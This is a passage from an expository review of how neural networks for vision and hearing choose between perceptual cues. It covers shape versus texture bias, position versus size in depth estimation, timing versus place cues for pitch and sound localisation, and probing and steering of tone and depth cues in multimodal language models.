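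These networks therefore encoded shape, even though it had little influence on their answers. But probes can also decode shape from untrained networks, so these results alone do not show that the networks learned anything about shape from training on photographs.

### Where current models stand

Not all image networks prefer texture to shape, but standard ones still do. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights had a shape bias of 87 percent on Geirhos and colleagues' test. *Visual Anagrams* still describes models such as ResNet-50 as typically choosing texture 70 to 80 percent of the time.

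Recent research has found further ways to change the preference through training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) modelled the training on the development of human vision. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used language to guide the training. On the paper's own set of pictures with conflicting cues, standard networks mostly followed texture, while the language-guided ones relied much more on shape.

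### Feature blindness

If training data fully explained why people and networks use different cues, both should choose the same cues when they learn the same new objects. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this in *Feature blindness*, using artificial objects whose category could be predicted from shape, from other features or from both. People relied on shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when those were better predictors. When no global feature such as shape was available, people failed to learn the categories. Convolutional networks preferred the other features and relied on them more as those features became more predictive.

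One reply is that people did not have the same training as the networks, because people came to the experiment after a lifetime in which shape had been a good guide to what things are. Funke and colleagues made a similar argument about judgements of sameness. Malhotra and colleagues anticipated this reply by testing a network that had already learned to favour shape. Even when they froze its convolutional layers, so that learning the new objects could not change them, the network still preferred the other features.

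That result weakens the reply but does not refute it. Frozen layers can encode many cues besides shape, and the new connections to the output can learn whichever best predicts the answer. The results with masked backgrounds also indicate that a network that favours shape in one test may have learned less about shape than its score suggests. No one has repeated the experiment with a network given anything like a child's visual experience.

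The experiment shows that a preference for shape can work differently in people and networks. People's preference carried over to new objects even when it was unhelpful, so if anything they were the ones who failed to use an available cue. The network's preference changed with the new data. This finding concerns which cue a learner chooses when several are available, so it does not count against the evidence that networks can learn to use shape when the task requires it.

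### Two ways to judge distance from one picture

A single photograph contains at least two cues to how far away a car is. One is its apparent size. If the car's real height is H, its height in the image is h pixels and the camera's focal length is f pixels, its distance is

Z = f · H / h

The other cue is its vertical position. On a flat road, the point where the car touches the ground appears closer to the horizon the farther away the car is. For a camera at height Y above the road, with the contact point at height y in the image and the horizon at y₀, measured downwards,

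Z = f · Y / (y − y₀)

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the car is 1.4 metres tall. At 10 metres, the car is 140 pixels tall in the image and touches the road 150 pixels below the horizon. At 20 metres, these numbers halve to 70 and 75. Either cue is enough to work out the distance, but using the car's height in the image requires the network to recognise the car and have learned the typical height of cars, while using the point where it touches the road requires the position of the camera.

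### Pasting cars into road scenes

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) separated these cues in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* They tested four published networks that estimate the distance of every pixel: MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. The test images came from KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a moving car.

The researchers cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into free spaces in other scenes, such as an empty lane. They then made each object appear to move away in small steps, up to three times its original distance. In one set of images, both its size and its position changed correctly. In the second set only its size changed, and in the third only its position. The researchers measured the estimated distance on a flat part of the car's front or rear, so that errors in the car's estimated length would not affect the result.

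| Cue that changes | A car moved to twice its distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Size and position | Half as tall, and halfway to the horizon | Roughly correct in three networks, too large in LKVOLearner |
| Position only | Same height, but halfway to the horizon | Increases roughly as it should, with larger errors |
| Size only | Half as tall, in the same place | No change in any network |

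All four networks used vertical position. Changing size alone had no effect, but the estimates became less accurate when position changed and size stayed fixed. Size may therefore have influenced the estimates in combination with position, or the networks may have responded badly to cars that looked too large for their place on the road.

The pictures in which only the car's size changed were a cue-conflict test, because its position still indicated the original distance. They show that these trained models used position and not size in ordinary-looking scenes where position was available, but the models might still be able to use size when it is the only cue. To test this, researchers would have to hide the point where the car meets the road or make the car's position uninformative.

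### What happens when the camera tilts

Position gives the right distance only if the network accounts for where the camera is pointing. Suppose the camera in the example tilts up slightly, moving everything in the picture down by 10 pixels. A car 50 metres away still touches the road 30 pixels below the horizon. A network that uses the old horizon position would measure 40 pixels and estimate 37.5 metres.

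Van Dijk and de Croon imitated camera tilt by cropping the pictures at different heights, which moved the horizon by up to 30 pixels, equivalent to about two or three degrees. All four networks detected the change but underestimated it. In an earlier version of the paper, the horizon in MonoDepth's distance estimates moved by about 0.71 pixels for every pixel of real movement. The networks also underestimated how far the camera had rolled to one side.

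Tilt affected the estimated distance to obstacles in both networks where the researchers could measure the effect. The other two networks give distances only up to an unknown scale, according to van Dijk and de Croon's poster about the work. Cropping does not change how far a car is below the horizon in the image, so a network that measured this gap correctly would have estimated the same distance to the car. These networks apparently relied at least partly on the car's position in the frame.

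### Why a fixed camera makes size redundant

The KITTI camera was bolted to one car, so its height and focal length stayed the same, and its tilt changed only slightly as the car bounced or the road sloped. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) explain in *GenDepth* that when the camera is fixed, every quantity in the formula for position is constant except the vertical position itself. The network can therefore learn a direct mapping from position to distance, and training gives it no incentive to estimate the camera's height or tilt.

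A network can use position to estimate the depth of the road surface and of unfamiliar objects, but it can use size only for objects whose real size it has learned. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* that networks neglect size because almost every training picture contains the position cue, while other cues are rarer. We would expect this, because a readily available cue slows the learning of a redundant one.

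The mapping fails if the camera changes. If we lower the camera in the example to 1.2 metres, a car 20 metres away touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon, and the old mapping gives 25 metres. *CHARM3R* (2025) proves that a simple model of such a network overestimates distances when the camera is lower than in training and underestimates them when it is higher.

Koledić and colleagues trained a network with one fixed camera in a driving simulator, then changed the camera's tilt, height or other properties one at a time. The network still found the edges of objects, but its distance estimates for the road and the objects on it became much less accurate. Most of the errors were those expected if the network used the position cue, but some were not, so it must have used other cues as well.

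### Retraining with other cameras

The study of the four networks does not show why they neglected size, because it tested only trained models. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the cause could be too little variation in the training pictures or some property of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with changes of scale. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to retrain the same architectures on pictures in which position is unreliable and then repeat the test with pasted cars.

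Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020), in *Camera Pose Matters*, trained networks on indoor scenes and made extra training pictures by virtually rotating the camera and recalculating every distance. They also gave the network the camera's height and angles as an input. Each change improved distance estimates for unusual camera angles, and the two together worked best. Networks can therefore learn to handle a changing camera, but they may do so by using position more skilfully rather than by starting to use size.

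GenDepth applies a similar approach to driving scenes. Koledić and colleagues trained a network on simulated scenes from many different cameras and real scenes from only one, and gave it the camera's geometry as an input. At first, the network learned to ignore this input when it recognised a real scene, because the camera never varied in the real training pictures. It applied what it had learned from the simulator to real scenes only after the researchers made the two kinds of scene harder for it to tell apart. The final network estimated distances accurately on several real data sets with unfamiliar cameras.

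Mixing existing data sets may not be enough either, because a network could learn which camera goes with which surroundings. For example, if all the snowy scenes came from one car, the network could apply that car's mapping whenever snow appeared. *ViewpointDepth* (2024) notes that public driving data sets usually keep the vehicle and camera position fixed.

Other training methods aim to make networks use size. Peng and colleagues cut pictures horizontally and joined the pieces to parts of other pictures, sometimes swapping top and bottom, so that a low position no longer always meant a short distance. Another method enlarges a picture and crops it at random. If the enlargement doubles a car's height, training treats the car as half as far away. The car's position depends on where the crop falls, so position is no longer a reliable cue to distance, but size still is. Wang, Yu and Gao (2022)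 say in *PlaneDepth* that this encourages networks to use relative size.

These methods make it plausible that a network can learn to use size, but better distance estimates do not show which cue it has learned. The missing evidence is a test that changes only size, run on the same architecture before and after such training. Koledić and colleagues doubt that a network should stop using position, because size does not help in parts of a picture without familiar objects. Recent work tends to supply the camera's position instead. *DAPM* (2026), a system for drones, which fly at many heights and angles, calculates how far away flat ground would be at each pixel and gives the network this distance as an input.

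### The same test on a transformer

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) repeated the experiments with pasted objects on MonoDepth and on DPT, a network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. DPT relied less on the point where an object meets the ground, and its estimates were accurate at larger distances when size and position changed together. But changing size alone still had no effect on either network.

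The two networks also differed in how they detected obstacles. Van Dijk and de Croon had found that MonoDepth often missed a fridge or a dog pasted onto the road, treating it as part of the road surface, but detected it when they added a dark shadow under it. Nearly all cars in KITTI have such a shadow. DPT detected the unfamiliar objects with or without a shadow.

We can't attribute these differences to the transformer alone, because DPT was trained on a large mixture of other pictures before it was fine-tuned on KITTI. That earlier training also makes it harder to explain DPT's neglect of size by a fixed camera. DPT may have learned to use size from the earlier pictures and then stopped using it during fine-tuning, or it may still use size when position is unavailable. Testing DPT before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

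### Depth cues that probes can read

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) built *DepthCues*, a benchmark that tests whether image models encode six depth cues: height relative to the horizon, shadows, overlap between objects, perspective, size and the way textures become finer with distance. They froze 20 large image models and trained small non-linear probes to solve a task for each cue. For size, the task was to predict which of two objects in a picture was larger in reality, using the model's activity for both. For height, it was to locate the horizon in pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees.

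Recent, larger models generally did better on DepthCues, including some that were never trained to estimate distance. Depth Anything V2, which was trained to estimate distance, came first overall, but no model did consistently well on all six tasks. Models with better DepthCues results also tended to estimate distance better.

This is evidence that the models encode information needed to use these cues. To judge distance from size, however, a network must also compare real size with apparent size, so encoding which object is larger in reality is not enough. The correlation with distance estimates does not establish use either, because a generally better model could do well on both. Danier and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models on the six tasks improved their distance estimates. This suggests that learning about the cues helps, but it does not show that the models use size to judge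 distance.

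## Timing and pitch cues in networks that hear

The kind of evidence missing for distance cues exists for pitch. Researchers have removed a cue from the input of trained networks, and have also trained the same architectures without the cue that made the first one redundant. Both experiments are possible because the networks' input comes from a simulated ear, which researchers can alter.

### Place and timing

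The waveform of a sung note or a spoken vowel repeats many times a second. The rate of repetition is its fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. A sound that repeats 200 times a second contains harmonics at 200 Hz, 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, numbered from the lowest.

The cochlea, in the inner ear, spreads frequencies out along its length, and each fibre of the auditory nerve responds best to the frequency at its own position. The pattern of activity across the fibres is therefore a cue to pitch, called the place cue. For the 200 Hz sound, activity peaks at the positions for 200, 400 and 600 Hz. At higher frequencies, the peaks merge. The tenth and eleventh harmonics, at 2,000 and 2,200 Hz, are only 10 percent apart, so the same fibres respond to both.

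The other cue is timing. Nerve fibres tend to fire at the same point in each cycle of the sound wave, which researchers call phase locking. A fibre that follows the 200 Hz harmonic fires at intervals of 5 milliseconds or a multiple of that. Fibres that respond to both the tenth and eleventh harmonics also carry this rhythm, because the sum of the two waves grows and fades 200 times a second.

*Models optimized for real-world tasks* (Saddler and McDermott, 2024) reports that auditory nerve fibres in mammals other than humans can fire in time with sound frequencies up to about 3,000 to 5,000 Hz. Nobody can measure the limit directly in people, and hearing scientists still dispute how much the brain uses such precise timing for anything except locating sounds. In a simulated ear, researchers set the limit with a filter. Lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz blurs the firing over time, which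 removes nearly all the timing information but hardly changes which fibres are active.

### Pitch with and without timing

In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) trained networks to identify the fundamental frequency of speech and musical instruments in background noise. Each clip lasted 50 milliseconds, and the network chose among 700 narrow frequency ranges between 80 and 1,000 Hz. It received the firing rates of 100 simulated nerve fibres at 1,000 moments, so its input contained both place and timing cues. The researchers trained 400 architectures and kept the ten most accurate.

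The researchers then rescaled each fibre's activity so that all the fibres had the same average over the clip. This erased the peaks along the cochlea but kept the rhythm of each fibre's firing. Without retraining, the networks behaved almost exactly as before.

The same ten architectures can learn to use place. Saddler and colleagues trained them with a timing limit of 50 Hz, which left them little except place to go on, and they still learned to judge pitch, though less well. These networks needed larger differences to tell two pitches apart. They also got worse as tones got louder, probably because loud sounds drive many fibres to their maximum rate and flatten the peaks. People's judgements don't get worse with loudness in this way. Giving the networks 1,000 fibres instead of 100 helped only modestly.

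These architectures can therefore learn to judge pitch from place. Networks trained with precise timing also available did not need the pattern of peaks.

After the rescaling, the input still showed which fibre was following which rhythm, so some information about place remained. A test with "transposed tones" suggests that this mattered. These are high-frequency tones whose strength rises and falls at the rate of a low-frequency tone, so they deliver low-frequency timing to fibres that normally respond to high frequencies. Both people and networks distinguished them less accurately than pure tones, which contain a single frequency. The networks had learned to use timing from the fibres that normally carry it.

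The rescaling also can't show whether the original networks could use place cues when timing was unavailable, because they could still judge pitch from timing. One could test this by blurring the timing for a network that had trained with it and checking whether it could still judge pitch without retraining, much as one tests an image network on silhouettes.

The networks trained on place alone may have done worse because place carries less information about pitch, or because they did not learn to use all of it. Saddler and McDermott tested these explanations on a simpler task, telling two pure tones apart. Earlier researchers had calculated how well an ideal observer, the best possible system, would do on this task. Saddler and McDermott trained 120 architectures and kept the best ten. With a limit of 50 Hz, the networks came close to an ideal observer that uses only average firing rates.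 With a limit of 3,000 Hz, they came close to one that also uses the times at which each fibre fired. On this task, the networks learned to use nearly all the available information in both cases, so those without timing did worse because their input contained less information.

That result makes the same explanation plausible for the pitch of speech and music but does not establish it. The pitch task is harder, and the ten pitch architectures were those that performed best in a search that used normal timing. Other architectures might do better with place cues alone.

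The networks benefited little from timing more precise than the human ear is thought to provide. When Saddler and colleagues raised the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz, the networks became slightly worse at judging sounds that contained only high-numbered harmonics. One explanation they offer is that the networks came to rely more on very fine timing, which is less useful for such sounds. If so, the networks learned to use another cue less well because their input contained more timing information.

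### What the training sounds require

People judge pitch best when a sound contains low-numbered harmonics. The traditional explanation is that only these harmonics produce separate peaks in the cochlea. Saddler and colleagues tested this by changing the sounds they trained networks on while keeping the simulated ear and the network architectures the same. They then removed progressively more low-numbered harmonics from the test tones, measuring each time how well the networks told pitches apart.

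| Training sounds | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech and music in noise | Good with the fifth harmonic or a lower one present, poor without |
| The same sounds with low frequencies weakened (high-pass) | Much smaller difference between low and high harmonics |
| The same sounds with high frequencies weakened (low-pass) | Larger difference than with ordinary sounds |
| Artificial tones with the average spectrum of natural sounds reversed | Poor with low harmonics, good with only high ones |
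| Speech and music without noise | Much worse once the first two harmonics were missing |

Training on high-pass filtered sound made the networks less dependent on low-numbered harmonics, and training on the artificial tones made them favour high-numbered ones instead. Across the test conditions, the results of the networks trained on those tones had a correlation of −0.98 with human results. Networks with an ordinary simulated ear can therefore learn to get pitch from high-numbered harmonics alone. They normally favour the low ones because speech and music have more energy at low frequencies. The cochlea's tuning matters less than the traditional explanation suggests. Doubling the width of the tuning had no significant effect on the smallest pitch difference the networks could detect, and halving the width reduced that difference only from 0.32 to 0.27 percent.

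Removing noise from the training recordings made high-numbered harmonics redundant as a cue to pitch. In quiet recordings, the lowest harmonics are always audible and are enough to determine the pitch. Noise sometimes masks them, and the network then needs the higher ones. Networks trained in quiet apparently ignored the high-numbered harmonics, although these were at least as clear in their training data as in the noisy recordings.

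In another experiment, Saddler and colleagues replaced the simulated ear with filters that each network learned from the sound wave. The wave contains all the information that the ear receives, but these networks could get little pitch information from high-numbered harmonics. The learned filters tended to be tuned to lower frequencies than the ear's. The fixed, simulated ear had evidently put the information in a useful form that training on this task did not produce by itself.

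Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, found similar effects of the training environment on networks that locate sounds. They trained their main networks on natural sounds in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise. They trained others without echoes, without noise, or on artificial sounds that each covered a narrow range of frequencies.

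Echoes give false information about where a sound came from, but they arrive after the direct sound. When people hear two clicks from different places a few milliseconds apart, they hear one click at the place of the first, which is called the precedence effect. Networks trained with echoes also showed this effect, but networks trained without echoes did not. In the training data without echoes, later sounds were as reliable as earlier ones, so favouring the first click would not have improved the networks' accuracy.

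Training on narrow-band sounds affected a different cue. The folds of the outer ear strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, depending on how high the source is. Only a sound that covers many frequencies reveals this pattern. Networks trained on natural sounds depended on the pattern of their own simulated ears, and they generally judged height very poorly when the researchers played them sounds filtered by other people's ears. Networks trained on narrow-band sounds differed most from people on this test, presumably because they had never learned the cue. All the networks trained in unnatural conditions were also worse at locating sounds recorded in a real conference room.

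A network trained only to locate sounds may still encode what they are. *Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates “what” and “where” representations* describes a network whose middle layer separated sounds into six clusters by type, although its task did not require it to name them. *What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception* (2026) reports that localisation networks also separated voices by type and rooms by their echoes. It calls these attributes irrelevant to the task, but some might help. For example, a network that judges a source's height from its spectrum has to separate the outer ear's effect from the sound's own spectrum.

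### Words, voices and locations

Whether a network learns to use precise timing also depends on the task. Saddler and McDermott trained networks to recognise words, recognise voices and locate sounds, all in background noise. For each task, they trained ten architectures with timing limits of 3,000, 1,000, 320 and 50 Hz.

| Task | Cost of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Where most of the loss occurred |
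|---|---|---|
| Recognising words | 2.1 percentage points of accuracy | Between 320 and 50 Hz |
| Recognising voices | 10.5 percentage points of accuracy | Between 320 and 50 Hz |
| Locating sounds | 6.4 degrees of average error | Below 1,000 Hz |

The results don't support ranking the tasks by how much they need timing, partly because the researchers did not use the same architectures for all three. For locating sounds, they used the ten best designs from Francl and McDermott's search. For speech, they took the best design from an earlier study, made 20 variants by changing one property at a time, and kept the ten best. The localisation networks also received sound from two ears, in shorter clips and with a wider range of frequencies. A difference between locating sounds and recognising speech could therefore come from the designs or the input as well as the task. Degrees of error also can't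 be compared with percentages.

The choice of architectures weakens the comparison between words and voices much less. One network did both tasks on the same clips, sharing all layers except the output layers. Networks trained on only one of the two tasks gave similar results. In a further test with 43 kinds of background noise, timing improved voice recognition by an average of 14.9 points and word recognition by 2.3. The larger benefit for voices is well supported, but the exact ratio means little because the networks chose among 794 words and only 433 voices.

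Within each task, Saddler and McDermott trained the same ten architectures at every limit, so the losses in the table come from the change in timing. They acknowledge, however, that better designs or training methods might perform better without timing or benefit more from it.

#### What replaced the missing cue

A sound reaches the nearer ear slightly earlier and is slightly louder there, and both differences help to locate it. To see how much the networks relied on each cue, the researchers added a time or level difference between the ears and measured how far the networks' answers shifted. Networks with precise timing relied on time differences at low frequencies and level differences at high frequencies, as people do. Networks with timing limits of 320 or 50 Hz progressively lost their sensitivity to time differences and, at low frequencies, became more sensitive to level differences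 than people are. They also relied unusually heavily on the outer ear's filtering to tell left from right.

The input always contained level differences at low frequencies, but the architectures learned to give them little weight when good timing was available. Architectures that learned without good timing used them much more.

Training can also make a network sensitive to a cue that brings no measurable benefit. Networks with a 3,000 Hz limit could detect time differences of about 20 millionths of a second in tones up to 2,500 Hz, far above the frequencies at which people can do so. But they located natural sounds no better than networks with a 1,000 Hz limit. The researchers then changed the design so that the early layers processed each ear separately and reduced timing precision before later layers compared the two. The new networks lacked the extra sensitivity but located sounds in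 noise just as well.

#### Pitch as a cue to voices

Networks with precise timing recognised voices less well when the researchers raised or lowered the pitch, and so did people. Networks with timing limited to 50 Hz were less accurate on ordinary voices, but changing the pitch affected them much less. Saddler and McDermott explain that precise timing makes pitch a useful cue in noise, so networks that have it learn to rely on pitch and recognise voices less well when it changes.

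The earlier pitch study showed that networks can learn to judge pitch from place alone, so the voice networks with a 50 Hz limit might have learned to use pitch too, but apparently they hardly did. Pitch from place may not have been precise enough to help in noise, or the networks' input, which covered only 50 positions along the cochlea, may have contained too little information about pitch. Training the same voice networks to name the pitch as well would show whether they could extract it.

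#### A second task can strengthen a cue

An experiment with tone-vocoded speech suggests that learning a second task can lead a network to use a cue more. Tone vocoding splits speech into 32 frequency bands and replaces the rapid vibrations in each band with a tone of constant pitch that grows louder and softer as the original band did. The researchers measured how much more noise the networks could tolerate when the speech kept its original vibrations. The benefit was 4.1 decibels for networks trained only on words and 5.8 decibels for those trained on words and voices. Networks with a 50 Hz limit showed no benefit.

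Training on word recognition alone was therefore enough to make the networks use timing to some extent, even though removing timing reduced accuracy on ordinary speech so little. Saddler and McDermott suggest that voice recognition increased the effect because the two tasks share layers. A cue that one task barely needs may have more influence if training on another task develops it.

The experiment does not show exactly which timing cues the networks used. Networks whose simulated nerve fibres could follow vibrations only up to 1,000 Hz still benefited when the researchers restored vibrations well above that limit. The researchers propose that vocoding disturbs the relationship between harmonics and so weakens the slower rhythm at the fundamental frequency. Shifting the harmonics of speech out of line caused very similar difficulties, which supports this explanation.

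### Speech that people can follow and networks cannot

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested existing speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, whereas the studies so far trained networks repeatedly under different conditions. The recognisers included convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. The researchers cut speech into short pieces and shuffled, reversed, stretched or otherwise distorted them.

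The recognisers often succeeded and failed under the same conditions as people. For example, people can understand speech that is cut into pieces of up to about 50 milliseconds with each piece played backwards, and the recognisers showed a similar limit. Like people, they also handled slowed speech better than speech speeded up by the same factor.

The exception was "repackaged" speech, which is sped up and then broken up by silences. For example, a 250-millisecond piece played three times as fast lasts about 83 milliseconds, and adding 167 milliseconds of silence restores the original pace. People find the fast speech hard to follow but understand it much better when the silences make up for the lost time. None of the recognisers showed this recovery at any setting, and their errors increased steadily as the silences got longer.

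Adolfi and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the networks' design, and that new training regimes or larger networks would not solve it, because the leading explanations of the human recovery involve mechanisms the networks lack. One is that the brain has its own rhythms, and the silences bring the speech back into step with them. Another is that the brain processes speech at two timescales at once and can rely on the slower one when the faster one is distorted.

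These explanations may be right about people, but the experiment can't show whether the networks' design is at fault. Different architectures failed in the same way, but none had needed to handle repackaged speech in training, so silences in the middle of a word were unfamiliar to them all. Adolfi and colleagues did not retrain any of the recognisers, though they suggest that adding distorted speech to the training data might make networks more robust.

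Researchers could train the same architectures on speech with some combinations of speed and silence, then test them on others. If the networks' performance then recovered, people might be able to do the same without special practice because of their wider experience of sound, rather than because of a mechanism that networks lack.

### Selective listening with different designs

Researchers can show that design matters by keeping the training the same and changing the architecture. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) did this in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, with networks that had to follow one speaker among several. A network first received a sample of the target speaker's voice from the position the speaker would have in the mixture. It then received the mixture and had to identify the middle word the target speaker said.

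The researchers trained the networks only to recognise words, without specifying how to pick out the speaker. Their main design used the sample to set how strongly to amplify each feature of the mixture at every stage of processing. These networks learned to use both voice and location. They did better when the competing speaker was of the opposite sex, and when the competing voices came from either side of the target instead of the same place. Separating the voices vertically helped much less, and a new experiment found the same in people.

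Other designs learned less from the same data. Networks that could amplify features only at the last stage got no benefit from separating the voices in space. A plain network, which received the sample as extra input but had no built-in amplification, benefited less than the main design. Size does not explain these differences, because the plain network had about 69 million weights and the others about 62.6 million.

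Here the design clearly affected which cues the networks learned to use. But this does not prove that the weaker designs can't use location. Griffith and colleagues think it likely that a large enough plain network with enough data could match the main design, perhaps by learning to imitate the amplification.

### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant replaces the damaged part of the ear with electrodes that stimulate the auditory nerve directly, producing nerve signals very different from those of a healthy ear. In *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, Banerjee, Saddler and colleagues (2025) gave simulated implant signals to a network trained to recognise words with a normal ear. Without retraining, its accuracy was about as low as it could be.

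The network did better the more layers the researchers retrained. With all of them retrained, it recognised words well in quiet and far above chance in moderate noise, about as well as the best human implant users in their tests. Neither the architecture nor a complete lack of information in the signals therefore explains the first failure. The implant did lose some information, however. To get half the words right, the retrained network needed speech 7.92 decibels louder relative to the noise than a network with a normal ear did.

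Training on normal hearing produced early features that also helped with implant signals, even though the network could not use those signals before retraining. When the researchers retrained only the later layers, networks did better if the fixed early layers had learned from normal hearing than if those layers had random weights. The starting weights made little difference when the researchers retrained every layer.

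Banerjee and colleagues fully retrained networks to locate sounds with two implants, then tested them with artificial differences in time and level between the ears. The networks used level differences at high frequencies almost normally but were still practically insensitive to time differences. This was true for all the common ways of converting sound into electrical pulses, including one designed to convey some of the fine timing. Yet the researchers could measure the time differences in the signals at the electrodes.

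They suggest two likely causes. The electrical field from each electrode spreads to many nerve fibres, which may corrupt the time differences before they reach the network. Alternatively, the time differences may reach the network intact in quiet surroundings but be too unreliable to help amid the noise and echoes of the training data. Training the same networks in quiet rooms without echoes, on sounds that differ between the ears only in time, would help to distinguish the two causes.

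## Cues that a network represents but leaves out of its answer

The networks that judged pitch and located sounds were each trained end to end on one task. A chatbot that answers questions about recordings or pictures usually combines two networks that were trained separately, and the first can represent a cue that barely affects the second's answers.

### An encoder joined to a language model

The first network, the encoder, turns a recording or picture into a series of vectors, roughly one for each moment of sound or patch of the image. The second is a language model that has already learned to predict text. A small network between them, called the projector, converts the encoder's vectors to the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the words of the question and produces the answer.

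Developers usually train the combined model on questions about images, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). For speech, the training task may be to transcribe what someone said. An angry and a cheerful reading of a sentence then have the same right answer, so tone is irrelevant. If the task is to name the speaker's emotion, the words often reveal it, as in "I am really, really happy", and tone is redundant. The encoder may pass the tone on anyway, because networks often keep information that their task does not require. But this training does little to teach the language model to base its answers on tone.

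### Three ways to miss a tone of voice

When a speech model labels an angry voice "neutral", the answer does not show where the mistake arose. Peng and Nuchged distinguish three possible failures. In a failure of perception, the encoder and projector lose the difference between the tones, so it never reaches the language model. In a failure of interpretation, the difference reaches the language model, but the model's internal activity indicates the wrong tone. In a failure of use, the internal activity indicates the right tone, but the answer does not follow it.

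To separate them, Peng and Nuchged tested four models on three sets of recordings that differed in voice but hardly in wording. In one set, 72 British speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" once as a statement and once as a question. In the other two, actors spoke the same sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. One model had trained on one of these sets, so that pairing was left out, leaving eleven combinations of model and recordings.

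They first probed the encoder and the projector, both in the trained models and in copies with random weights. In three of the models, probes of the projector's output identified the emotion with 69 to 92 percent accuracy, about 30 points higher than in the random copies. In the study's only clear failure of perception, the fourth model, Phi-4, passed on the difference between questions and statements but not emotion. On one set of recordings, probe accuracy for emotion fell from 84 percent halfway through Phi-4's encoder to 54 percent after the projector, which was lower than in a random copy.

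To read the language model's inner layers, they used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model chooses its next word by comparing the vector h at the last position of its final layer with a stored vector u for each word:

score(word) = u(word) · h

The logit lens makes the same comparison with the vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "question" scores higher relative to "statement" when the speaker is asking something, that layer distinguishes the two in the model's own vocabulary. Unlike a probe, the lens has no weights to train, although Peng and Nuchged used the labels to pick the layer where it worked best.

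In eight of the eleven combinations, the lens ranked a recording of the right category above one from another category 81 to 100 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). In the other three, it did so only 56 to 63 percent of the time.

The last step was to measure how much the recordings affected the answers. Each model answered the same questions in three conditions. It received the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with the tone stated in words, such as "The speaker says (with anger)". The transcript alone shows what the model guesses from the words, and the stated tone shows how well it answers when it does not have to listen. The share of this range that the recording recovers is

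recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with stated tone − transcript)

On an additional set of emotional speech, Audio Flamingo 3 identified 20.7 percent of emotions from the transcript alone, 68.0 percent from the recording and 99.1 percent from the transcript with the tone stated. Its recovery was 60 percent, since the recording raised accuracy by 47.3 points over the transcript alone and stating the tone raised it by 78.4.

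| Recordings | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4 | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 36%, underused | 31%, underused | 30%, underused | 0%, underused |
| Emotion, first set | 48%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 92%, used | left out |
| Emotion, second set | 24%, partly misread | 16%, not perceived | 43%, underused | 59%, underused |

In seven of the eight combinations where the category was readable, the models underused it in their answers. Four of those seven cases involve intonation, and the evidence is weak for three of them. Linear probes extracted little usable information about intonation from these three models, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the estimate of 0.23 bits had a margin of error of 0.28, so it could be zero. The intonation set also contained only three pairs of sentences. The evidence is stronger for DeSTA2.5, which answered "statement" to every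 recording even though a probe could perfectly separate its internal states for questions and statements.

The recovery figures may also understate the models' ability. A model that reads "with anger" only has to repeat it, while some of the actors' emotions may be hard to hear. In the second set, Audio Flamingo 3 identified 57 percent of emotions on average in its answers, and a probe at its projector identified 69 percent. That gap is smaller than a recovery of 43 percent suggests, although a probe of a later layer found more information than the projector figure suggests.

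#### Pushing the answer towards a tone

Peng and Nuchged then edited the late layer where the lens had worked best. They averaged its vectors for angry and for neutral recordings and added a multiple of the difference to the vector for each new recording:

h → h + α · (μ_angry − μ_neutral)

They did the same for happy and sad voices and for questions and statements. In all 18 comparisons, the edit made the intended answer more probable. Copying in the vector from a recording with the opposite tone also shifted the probabilities as predicted. The layers after the edit therefore respond to this difference in tone.

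Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 37 percent of the angry recordings "angry" without the edit, 76 percent with α = 1 and all of them with α = 2. However, the edit pushes every recording the same way, so it can also make correct answers wrong. Suppose the score for "angry" minus the score for "neutral" is −1 for angry recordings and −3 for neutral ones. The model always answers "neutral", although the difference separates the two categories perfectly. Adding 2 to every difference makes all the answers right, while adding 4 makes the model answer "angry" every time. In the actual experiment, some recordings of the other category changed label at the strengths needed for full recovery. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the edit biases the model towards an answer rather than selectively restoring the correct one.

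The example also suggests that some of the underuse comes from a bias towards one answer. DeSTA2.5 was so biased towards "statement" that no edit of this kind overcame the bias, even at α = 8.

### Depth that the answer does not follow

The networks that estimated distances in road scenes relied on an object's vertical position and neglected its size. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested how both cues affect eleven current models that answer questions about pictures. They rendered scenes of two simple objects in a room and asked the models which was closer to the camera. In consistent scenes, the closer object was larger and lower in the picture. In size-conflict scenes it was smaller, and in vertical-conflict scenes it was higher, with the other cue neutral or nearly neutral. Shading, fog and a checkerboard floor were still valid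 depth cues.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in 94.4 percent of consistent scenes, 50.2 percent of size conflicts and 42.8 percent of vertical conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B answered correctly in only 7.4 percent of vertical conflicts, so it nearly always chose the lower object in those scenes.

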